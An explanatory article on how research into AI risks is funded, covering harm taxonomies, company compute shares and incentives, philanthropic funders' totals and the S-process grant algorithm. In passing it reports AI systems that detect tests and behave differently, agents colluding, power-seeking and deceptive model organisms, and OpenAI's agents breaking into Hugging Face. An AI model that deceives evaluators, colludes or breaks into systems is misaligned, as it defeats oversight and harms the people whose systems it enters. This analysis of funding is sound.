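# Funding for research into the risks of advanced AI, and which risks get too little

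## What research into AI risks includes

Research into the risks of advanced AI, or risk research for short, aims to find, measure or reduce the harms that AI systems can cause. It ranges from mathematical work on how models learn to fieldwork on how automation changes the skills of machine operators. AI companies, governments and a small group of philanthropic funders pay for it, and each defines the subject differently.

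AI safety research is the part of risk research aimed at making AI systems reliable, secure and responsive to human direction. It includes alignment, the effort to make a system pursue what its developers and users intend, and interpretability, the effort to explain how a model produces its behaviour by examining its internals. Much of this work concerns the models of frontier companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train AI at or near the highest level of capability.

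### Kinds of harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use means using AI for fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks or weapons. Malfunctions occur when systems fail at their task or escape human control. Systemic risks come from widespread use and include job losses and people becoming less able to make their own decisions.

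This classification is narrower than the one in the 2025 edition, which also dealt with bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues now cover only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability and leave the rest to other bodies, including the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 groups its findings into seven domains, among them the economy, the environment and human rights. The longest list is *The AI risk repository*, in which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They found that writers on AI risk often use one word for different problems and different words for the same problem. Their list includes environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems, neither of which has a chapter in the international report.

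Alignment research studies AI systems that act against their developers' intent. The problem begins in training, because the mathematical objective used to train a model captures only part of what its developer wants. The UK AI Security Institute describes one project on this problem in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is designing Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should leave it less room for hidden aims. Alignment research also includes work on controlling AI systems that their developers cannot fully trust.

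An unreliable or insecure AI system can do harm even when its aims don't conflict with people's. It may invent a fact, write faulty code or leak private data. The UK AI Security Institute announced 20 projects in *Strengthening AI Resilience*. In one, the company Newtons Tree is studying how to bring language models into clinical work under proper oversight. A team at Imperial College London is building a way to run AI models that keeps the data they process confidential.

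Misuse research deals with people who use AI to do deliberate harm. In biology, the California Institute of Technology is developing BioSentinel, which uses AI to detect dangerous molecules that imitate proteins. The institute is one of 11 grantees in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that frontier companies set up. In computer security, the difficulty is that a model able to find and fix a flaw can also exploit it. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab suggests training a model further on defensive skills and measuring how much defenders and attackers each gain.

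BioSentinel is a biosecurity project. Biosecurity means preventing the deliberate misuse of biology. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can check each order for the genes of dangerous viruses. Biosafety means preventing accidental harm from biological work, for example by studying viruses in a sealed laboratory with filtered air so that they can't get out. It also covers accidental harm from organisms that people release on purpose. Biosecurity and biosafety overlap in practice, but a funder can support one and ignore the other.

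A broad fourth kind of research covers AI's effects on work, institutions and fairness. Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London leads a project on the skills that workplaces need to counter the risks of AI. A team at Ulster University is examining the use of AI agents, which are systems that act with limited human supervision, in judicial decisions. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) cites Obermeyer and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that a health algorithm already in use referred too few Black patients for care.

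Some harms appear only when several AI systems interact. Two agents that each pass every test alone may still learn to collude when put together. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh are putting agents into competitive and cooperative games to see whether such behaviour emerges without anyone designing it.

Environmental harm from AI comes from the electricity that data centres use and from the materials used and carbon emitted in making the hardware. One study, reported by the trade outlet PPC Land in *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, put the probability of catastrophic environmental harm at 17% on current trends and 12% if governments and organisations try to reduce it. A single probability falls well short of an environmental risk assessment, which is a structured estimate of the harm that a product, organism or activity could do to ecosystems.

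Research on AI welfare concerns harm to the AI systems themselves. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes the subject as the ethics of how to treat AI systems that may be sentient (able to have experiences). A project might test whether a model's statements about its own states match anything researchers can find inside the model. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a survey of papers at three large machine learning conferences, found two on AI welfare among 2,328 on AI safety. The survey leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, where a good deal of safety research appears, so there is certainly more work on AI welfare than it counted.

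### Technical research, evaluation and policy research

Researchers can approach any of these harms in three ways. For example, a chatbot could help a novice make a biological weapon. A technical researcher tries to change the system, for instance by removing hazardous biology from the text it learns from. An evaluator measures the danger with an evaluation, which is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Here, that might be an uplift study, which compares people who have the chatbot with people who have only the internet. A policy researcher studies what rules and institutions are needed, such as what test result should stop a release or who should pay if the safeguards fail.

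Research into AI risks includes evaluation, where methods are still poor, so funding has to pay for inventing tests as well as running them. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and what they do in use. In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests were nearly the same as those of the more reliable versions. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a good result may show only how a model behaves when it recognizes a test.

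### Why the boundaries matter

Estimates of how much research there is, and how much money it gets, depend on what is included. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorts 6,442 papers by the vocabulary they use. It finds that 2,874 use only the terms of AI safety, 2,959 use only those of AI ethics, and 609 mix the two. A strict count of safety research includes only the first group. Adding the mixed papers raises the count by a fifth, to 3,483, and including the ethics papers as well brings it to more than double the strict count.

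Published counts differ in their definitions and in the papers they start from. Silva and *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* both gave a language model the title and abstract of every paper and a definition of safety that excludes fairness and general reliability. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) includes reliability and policy research, but covers only papers on generative AI from selected companies and universities.

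| Count | Papers examined | What qualifies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 55,794 at three machine learning conferences, 2019 to 2026 | Safety of frontier systems and misalignment | 2,328 (4.2%) |
| Silva | 69,290 at ten conferences, three of them on ethics, 2020 to 2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | 2,182 (3.1%) |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | 9,439 on generative AI, January 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability, technical and policy | 1,178 (12.5%) |

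Safety research appears three or four times as common in the last row as in the first two, though none of the three figures is wrong. All three also average over several years of fast growth. In the first survey, the share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

The line between safety and ethics is also disputed. Silva found that direct harms to society come up in 78% of ethics papers but in just 11% of safety papers, and that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Silva concludes that the field treats harm to some people as catastrophe and harm to others as mere bias. Part of the gap comes from how Silva sorted the papers. Silva put each paper in only one class and counted discrimination as ethics, so a paper on racial harm would seldom be classed as safety. But most companies draw the same line in their safety frameworks, and Silva argues that those frameworks determine which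 evaluations get built and, through them, which research can get funded and published.

Funding totals also depend on which research is counted. The UK AI Security Institute ran the programmes that funded both Scientist AI and the Queen Mary project on workplaces. A total for alignment research would include Scientist AI but not the Queen Mary project, while a total for risk research would include both.

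### Where the money comes from and what form it takes

Companies mostly employ their own risk researchers, though they also give money and computing to outsiders. Philanthropic funders mainly give grants to universities, non-profits and individuals. One of them, the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the safety papers in the conference survey. Governments staff their own institutes and fund researchers elsewhere. They can also impose a set-aside, a rule that reserves a fixed share of a technology budget for research into that technology's risks.

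An employer who pays a researcher's salary usually chooses the topic. A grant supports a project the researcher has proposed, and a contract pays for work the funder has specified, such as testing one model by a certain date. Many funders find grantees through a call for proposals, which lists topics and invites applications. For the 20 projects in *Strengthening AI Resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute made the final choice. Each winner received a seed grant of up to £200,000.

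Donated computing matters because most universities cannot afford enough for experiments on large models. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service. DARPA (the US defence research agency) and two civilian partners offer university teams frontier-scale computing and access to frontier models through DARPA's *AI Forge* call.

A single fund can combine several kinds of funders and support. The backers of the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* include governments, charities and companies, and it offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million, computing credits, expert advice and venture capital. OpenAI accounts for £5.6 million of the £27 million total, so recording the whole sum as government spending would count company money as public. The total is also a commitment, which is money promised, often over several years. A fund can announce a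 commitment long before it finishes disbursing the money, or paying it out.

### Terms for judging where money should go

A public good is something that benefits people who did not pay for it. If one company pays for a method of detecting hidden flaws in AI models and publishes it, every rival can use it free. Private buyers therefore fund too little of this kind of work. Bengio and colleagues describe a related weakness in the market: many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of faked intimate images, so the company that could prevent the harm does not bear all of it.

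Marginal value is the good that the next dollar does, as distinct from the average dollar. The first smoke alarm in a house may save a family, while the tenth adds almost nothing, even though the ten together were well worth their price. A topic is underfunded when another dollar would do more good there than elsewhere. The size of its budget alone doesn't show whether this is the case.

Neglectedness is how few resources a problem already receives relative to its size. If two diseases kill equally many people, but one has 5,000 researchers and the other has five, the second is more neglected. For AI risks, it is easier to find out how many resources a problem receives than how large it is. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, in *Risk Subdomain*, rated a large collection of AI governance documents and found that AI welfare, interacting AI systems and environmental harm were among the five least-covered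 subjects. This coverage is a measure of attention, and measuring neglect would also require an estimate of how large each problem is.

Research is independent when its funding, access and freedom to publish do not depend on the party under study. A university team meets all three conditions if it uses public money to test a publicly available chatbot and publishes without asking the company's permission. A team that needs the company's computing credits or its approval of the final text is not independent, even if its members are honest. Public money meets only the funding condition. Leading companies keep internal systems more capable than the ones they release, and developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so outsiders can seldom build their own copy to check what a company reports.

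## What AI companies pay for

A frontier AI company decides whether to fund a piece of risk research by weighing the cost against its own expected gain. Computing usually costs more than researchers' pay. The gain may be a more useful product, fewer damaging incidents or an easier time with regulators. But much of the benefit of risk research goes to people outside the company and doesn't appear in its accounts.

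### What the research costs

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Its computing spending that quarter was equal to 58% of its revenue, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Most of the computing goes into research and development (R&D). Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing shows that it spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

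A safety experiment can cost a company more than the price of the chips it uses, because the company also gives up what those chips would have earned by training the next model or serving paying customers. This is true even of a company with plenty of cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, and expects the company to need more computing than that. Economists have begun to model how companies make this choice. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats computing as a stock that a company divides among capability research, safety research and customers.

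### What the company gets back

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes three ways safety research can benefit a company commercially. Such research can protect the company's reputation, which helps attract customers and skilled staff. It can help the company comply with regulations, for instance if a law requires companies to explain their AI systems' decisions. And it can make the product more useful. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a safety technique. It also made chatbots more helpful, which gave companies a commercial reason to fund it.

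Suppose a company can choose between two $10 million projects. One stops its chatbot from giving offensive answers, which brings in $15 million of extra sales and spares outsiders $5 million of harm. The other studies how AI agents from rival companies might collude on prices, which brings in $2 million and spares outsiders $50 million of harm. The collusion study does more than twice as much good in total, but the company would lose $8 million on it.

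More generally, let R be the company's return from a research project, H the harm the project spares outsiders, and C its cost. A company that counts only its own return funds the project if R > C, but the project is worth doing if R + H > C. When C lies between R and R + H, the research goes unfunded unless someone else pays.

Company funding favours research that improves a product people already buy, prevents the kind of misuse that makes headlines, or produces a test result that a regulator wants. Research on harms that nobody can trace to one company is less likely to be funded. If agents from several developers interact badly, no single developer takes all the blame, and none would capture all the benefit of a fix. The same is true of slow changes in employment or in people's skills. Environmental harm is a mixed case, because a company pays for its electricity and so has a reason to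 use less, but it may pay nothing for the carbon that the power station emits.

Companies also have little reason to fund work that will not benefit them soon. A new kind of AI system that is safe by design might take many years to develop and do nothing for the next release. Inside a company, it is even harder to justify a study that might show that a profitable product should not be on sale. Once a safety method is published, any company can use it, so each company has a reason to keep its own methods secret or leave the research to another company.

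Companies also act for reasons other than profit. Delaney and colleagues note that the desire to reduce large-scale AI risks was an important motive for founding Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. The law can also require directors to consider outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty in safety and security decisions, where they must consider only the company's mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required this when they allowed OpenAI to restructure, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) explains.

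None of these duties sets how much a company must spend on research, and a company that spends much more on safety than its rivals puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say the race for AI supremacy may be incompatible with the push for safety. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own initiative, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does the same.

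### Company papers by topic

Delaney and colleagues collected safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, counting papers from the server only if the first author worked at one of the three companies. They kept the 80 papers relevant to preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigned each to the topic that fitted it best.

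| Topic | What the research does | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Trains models on people's preferences, including where people struggle to judge the output | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Turns a model's internals into concepts that people can understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Improves a model's worst behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Tests models for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
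| Power-seeking tendencies | Detects and reduces attempts by a model to gain power | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Gets models to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Builds systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Removes a model's ability to do some dangerous tasks | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Creates simple examples of deceptive AI on which to try out remedies | 1 | 1% |
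| Multi-agent safety | Reduces risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AI | Limits the damage a misaligned model can do | 0 | 0% |

The areas with the most and fewest papers in the table mostly fit companies' incentives. Human feedback, which directly improves the product, has the most papers. Multi-agent safety has none. A lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation, because Google DeepMind published general research on how agents interact and so had people who could do the work.

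Interpretability fits this pattern less well, because it did little for the products of the time. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability research is relatively safe to publish, while some robustness research would teach attackers how to defeat a safeguard. This may partly explain why companies publish interpretability research, and it also means they may do more robustness research than their papers suggest.

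The dataset is also incomplete. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the study, Arthur Conmy estimated that the dataset missed about half of Google DeepMind's output on mechanistic interpretability. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, though a great many papers on multi-agent safety would have to be missing for the topic to match human feedback.

Given these incentives, Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to become much more interested in three topics with few or no papers: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They were right to leave control off this list, although it had no papers either. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work that adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI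 said it would not pass the cost on to customers. It also paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. These changes followed a breach, the kind of event that makes control valuable to the company itself.

The rest of the forecast has held up less well. In 2026 Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and others in a call for research on multi-agent safety worth up to $10 million in total (Manifund, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab invites proposals on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly in many others. Both offers are to outside researchers, so companies may want these questions answered without wanting to assign many of their own staff to them.

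The 2024 study left out research on systems already in use and on the social settings around them, so it can't show whether companies neglect effects on work or the environment. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, published in 2025, includes research on AI systems after release. It also adds Meta and Microsoft to the original three companies and compares all five with six American universities.

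### Shares of computing and staff

How much of its computing a company gives to a type of research is a better guide to what it pays for than the papers it publishes. OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing for safety research in 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to study how people could control AI much more capable than themselves and pledged 20% of its computing to the work.

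About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. Its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total use never came near 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. A non-profit controlled the company at the time, but that did not protect the team's budget.

OpenAI had also never clearly defined the 20%. A fifth of all its future computing would have been far more than a fifth of what it had in 2023, because the company was growing fast. Josh You finds that OpenAI's spending on computing roughly triples each year. At that rate, 20% of one year's computing budget is under 7% of the next year's and about 2% of the budget for the year after.

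Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its R&D computing from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). R&D that AI systems carried out themselves used about 12%. Anthropic argues in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public needs such numbers because outsiders cannot otherwise see what happens inside AI companies. It would expect the numbers to shift if companies agreed to slow development together.

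The 6% is a share of R&D computing and excludes the computing that serves customers, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%. If R&D used two-thirds of all Anthropic's computing, safety work would account for 4% of the total. More than half of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D. If safety work had the same 6% share in those months, it used between $270 million and $530 million of computing. Even the lower figure is several times the £27 million that the UK's Alignment Project has raised from all its backers.

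How much of this is research depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work. Delaney and colleagues say there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research, and training on human feedback could count as either. If monitoring counts as safety work, a company could report a high safety share by running expensive monitors on its agents while funding little research that anyone else could use.

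An outside check would help. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that every company log how much computing each job uses, along with details such as the model and the type of work. The log would sort jobs into capability research and everything else, and the company would publish the totals. Dean and Larsen concede that a company could game the basic version, but they think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to check whether a company has moved a large part of its computing out of capability research, but it is too coarse to verify a safety share of around 6%.

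Staff numbers can mislead as well. In early 2026 OpenAI broke up another group, its mission alignment team. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reports that the leader took a new role and the other six or seven members moved to different parts of the company. A spokesperson called this a routine reorganisation and said they were still doing similar work. If so, counting people on teams with "alignment" in their name would show a cut even though the work had continued. It would also miss a real cut if a company kept the team but changed what its members did.

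### Money and computing for outsiders

Companies' programs for outside researchers are small compared with these internal budgets. The frontier companies' main joint program is the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. The fund paid out most of its money in 2024 and 2025, and as of November 2026 it had announced no new grantees since December 2025. Manifund, a grantmaking platform, believes the fund is winding down. The Forum says it will use the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks.

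A joint fund is a sensible way for AI companies to pay for research that their rivals can also use, since all of them share the cost. But each company still does best if the others pay, and nothing requires any of them to refill the fund.

The largest recent pledge comes from the chip supplier Nvidia, which in October 2026 promised computing worth $250 million over five years to British university research on the safety of AI agents, as The News International (2026) reported in *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*. The researchers will receive computing capacity but no grant payments (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*, 2026). The universities include Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London, but the division among them was still unsettled when the pledge was announced (Radar Digital, *Nvidia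 announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK*, 2026). They will get access through Nvidia's cloud partners in Britain (Carrillo, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, 2026), so the gift also brings users to companies that run Nvidia's chips.

Unlike cash, credits and donated capacity cannot pay salaries. A laboratory with $1 million of computing and no money for staff may leave much of it unused, though computing may be exactly what a university team needs if it already has staff but lacks chips. The stated value of credits and donated capacity can also exceed what they cost the giver. If a supplier charges $4 for an hour of computing that costs it $1 to provide, a $50,000 credit costs the supplier $12,500 if the chips would otherwise have stood idle. If paying customers were waiting for those chips, the credit costs the supplier the full $50,000 in lost sales.

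Computing credits also influence which research gets done, because they are much more useful to researchers who train and test models than to those who interview workers, measure pollution or study viruses in a laboratory. A large pledge of credits can therefore raise total support for risk research while adding almost nothing to research on some risks.

The grants from Thinking Machines Lab show how narrow the selection can be. The company had recently released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and its credits go only to safety research on models of this kind. Its suggested topics include safeguards that still work after further training, filters that remove hazardous material from training data, and ways to estimate how much harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do. Research on these topics is useful, and a company that releases open-weight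 models also needs it.

Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers, committed $5 million to safety research in September 2026. Its awards cover researchers' hours, fees for using AI models, conference stipends and the time of experts from Mercor's own platform. According to Manifund, applicants must be based in the United States or Britain, the money goes to their institution, and small startups can apply only if they do not sell AI training data. The last condition rules out Mercor's competitors. The fund's areas of interest are all technical: misalignment, interpretability, control and models' ability to recognise tests.

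A company can also give money and let someone else choose the projects, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft do when they contribute to the Alignment Project. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has its own grant programme.

### The case for access to the strongest models

One argument for AI companies doing risk research themselves is that the best work needs the most capable models and the records of how people use them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies this argument to measuring how far AI is speeding up AI development. Public tests go out of date quickly. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers, AI systems' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. METR, a non-profit evaluator, found that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours,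 close to the limit of what METR's tests could measure. Even a perfect public test would not show how much faster a company's own researchers work with AI, and Anthropic concludes that only evidence from inside AI companies can show this.

The argument is strong for this question, and it extends to any dangerous behaviour that appears first in unreleased models. It is much weaker for other subjects. Delaney and colleagues think universities may be particularly well suited to interpretability, since researchers can improve the methods without the largest models. Research on whether people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model requires only a copy of that model.

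Researchers who need inside access don't have to be employees. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. How much the public would learn depends on the terms. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and could say whether its findings relied on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check most of the evidence behind them.

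## How philanthropic money is given out

The whole AI safety field spent roughly $9 million in 2017, according to an early estimate. In 2026 its largest funder alone, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), expects to commit more than $1 billion. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

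Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Field-building means training people and helping them enter the field. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published in March, Alexander Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 because staff would spend much of their time helping to start new organisations. By September, however, the total was on course to almost triple. The letter also shows that much of the money doesn't pay for research. The technical AI safety team gave $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, and the rest of the 2025 total of $351 million, more than half, went to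 security and field-building.

### Adding up the funders

Manifund keeps a running count of 13 funders. Its figures as of November 1, 2026 add up as follows.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | The funder's own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate by Manifund |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
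| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit of its plan, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | $100M | Plan, with over $60M raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Recommendations in its main round |
| Seven smaller funders | $32M | $138M | Mostly estimates and forecasts |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M | |

Longview advises wealthy donors on where to give. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, focuses on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and funds work mainly in Asia and Europe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026.

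Coefficient supplied 72% of the 2025 total and accounts for 54% of the total expected for 2026. These shares understate how much of the money comes from a few donors, because Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient, is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million round.

The table includes some money twice. BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, trains people for AI safety work and makes small grants, partly with money from Coefficient that may also be in Coefficient's total. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund's platform, so both funders' totals include that sum. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, put about $2 million into a new platform called Lightcone Commons, and that money is also in both totals. A joint call for proposals worth around $10 million, described in Astralis Foundation's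 *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), may be in the totals of both Astralis and Macroscopic. If Coefficient paid for all of BlueDot's grants, these four overlaps would come to about $26 million, or 1.4% of the total. The figures for donor advisers could include larger overlaps. Longview counts money it directs for other people, who may give through another fund in the table.

Plans add much more uncertainty to the total than double counting does. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, its term for work on biological and computer security, model safety and AI's effects on young people. It had not published a list of these grants by November. Longview currently says only that it expects 2026 to be substantially bigger than 2025. A more cautious count would use $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the $60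 million that Astralis had already raised, and the 2025 figures for Longview and Macroscopic. Without the overlaps, the total would then be about $1.46 billion, and Coefficient's share would rise to 69%.

The 2025 column has no figure for Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and leaves out about $7 million from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. But it also includes everything the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave, although *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the AI part at about $29 million of $34 million. Philanthropic giving clearly rose steeply between the two years, but the ratio of 3.3 between the totals is unreliable.

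Public grant databases are even less reliable for the current year. When Manifund checked Coefficient's lists in the autumn, they showed $287 million in AI and general catastrophic-risk grants for 2026, compared with $409 million for 2025. The lists omitted three grants worth at least $240 million in total, so Coefficient only appeared to be cutting back. Figures for past years also change as funders reclassify or redate grants, and one of Coefficient's 2025 totals fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks.

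Most of these sums are commitments, and a multi-year grant counts in full in the year it is awarded. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million across all its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million. Research spending in 2026 will therefore be well below $1.85 billion, even if every funder eventually pays everything it has committed.

### Grants chosen by staff

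Coefficient's staff find most of the projects it funds through their own research, though it also issues calls for proposals. If nobody is doing work they want to fund, staff may recruit a founder and help set up an organisation. A grantmaker then investigates the project and can change it, for instance by encouraging the team to request more computing power or higher salaries. If the grantmaker recommends the project, a typical grant needs active approval from only one other person.

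Coefficient adopted this rule to speed up its decisions. It recently approved $10 million for the mathematician and Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation.

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant to date is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous alignment research on a large scale. Staff believed in the team and wanted more of this kind of research, so they funded it at full size from the start. The grant is nearly as large as Coefficient's total commitment to the field in 2024.

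Coefficient used to start with much smaller grants. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A small first grant lets a funder see some results before it pays for more. Coefficient gave up most of that protection with Resolution because it thinks highly capable AI may arrive within a few years, and an organisation that starts small could then reach full size too late to matter.

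Two other large grants went to organisations with track records. Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory that did early work on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. Redwood's chief scientist also helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will get $68 million over three years, more than twice what Coefficient gave it over the previous four. It plans to roughly triple its capacity.

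This way of choosing grants suits projects that need a lot of help before anyone can fund them. Berger writes that many of Coefficient's best grants went to such projects, where the hard part was finding a founder and the decision was easy once there was something to fund. The drawback is that a few people's views decide most of what the field does. Berger recognises this danger and warns against funders who think they have all the answers and treat the organisations they support like subcontractors.

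### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money using the S-process, which needs much less agreement. Several evaluators, called Recommenders, estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each project, and an algorithm turns their estimates into grants.

An applicant normally enters through a Speculation Grant, a quick award from one of about 40 people who each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give. Recipients are guaranteed a place in the next round. The Recommenders then study the applications and state how the value of another dollar to each project falls as its funding grows. For example, the first $100,000 might pay for an essential researcher and the fifth $100,000 for a nicer office.

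The algorithm uses these values to simulate a set of grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Recommenders discuss the results, vote on which topics to discuss next and keep revising their values until the last meeting ends. The funders similarly state how much they value deferring to each Recommender, and they may also adjust the final amounts.

This invented example simplifies the procedure. A funder has $600,000 and trusts two evaluators equally, so each controls $300,000. The evaluators score each successive $100,000 that each of three projects could receive as follows.

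| Invented project | Evaluator A's scores for the first, second and third $100,000 | Evaluator B's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of interacting AI agents | 10, 6, 2 | 8, 4, 1 |
| Laboratory biosafety | 7, 5, 3 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Survey of workers | 1, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 3 |

The algorithm alternates between the two evaluators. On each turn, it gives $100,000 of one evaluator's money to the project where that evaluator thinks it would do the most good, given what the project has already received from both.

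1. A's first $100,000 goes to the agent tests, which A scores at 10.
2. B also likes the agent tests, but they have their first $100,000 already, and B scores the second at only 4. B's money goes to the survey, at 9.
3. A's next choice is biosafety, at 7, ahead of a second payment to the agent tests, at 6.
4. B gives the survey a second payment, at 7.
5. A gives the agent tests a second payment, at 6.
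6. B gives the survey a third payment, at 3.

The survey receives $300,000, the agent tests $200,000 and biosafety $100,000. The survey gets the most money even though Evaluator A thinks it is almost worthless, because one enthusiastic evaluator with a budget is enough to fund a project. If the algorithm had averaged the two sets of scores instead, each project would have received $200,000.

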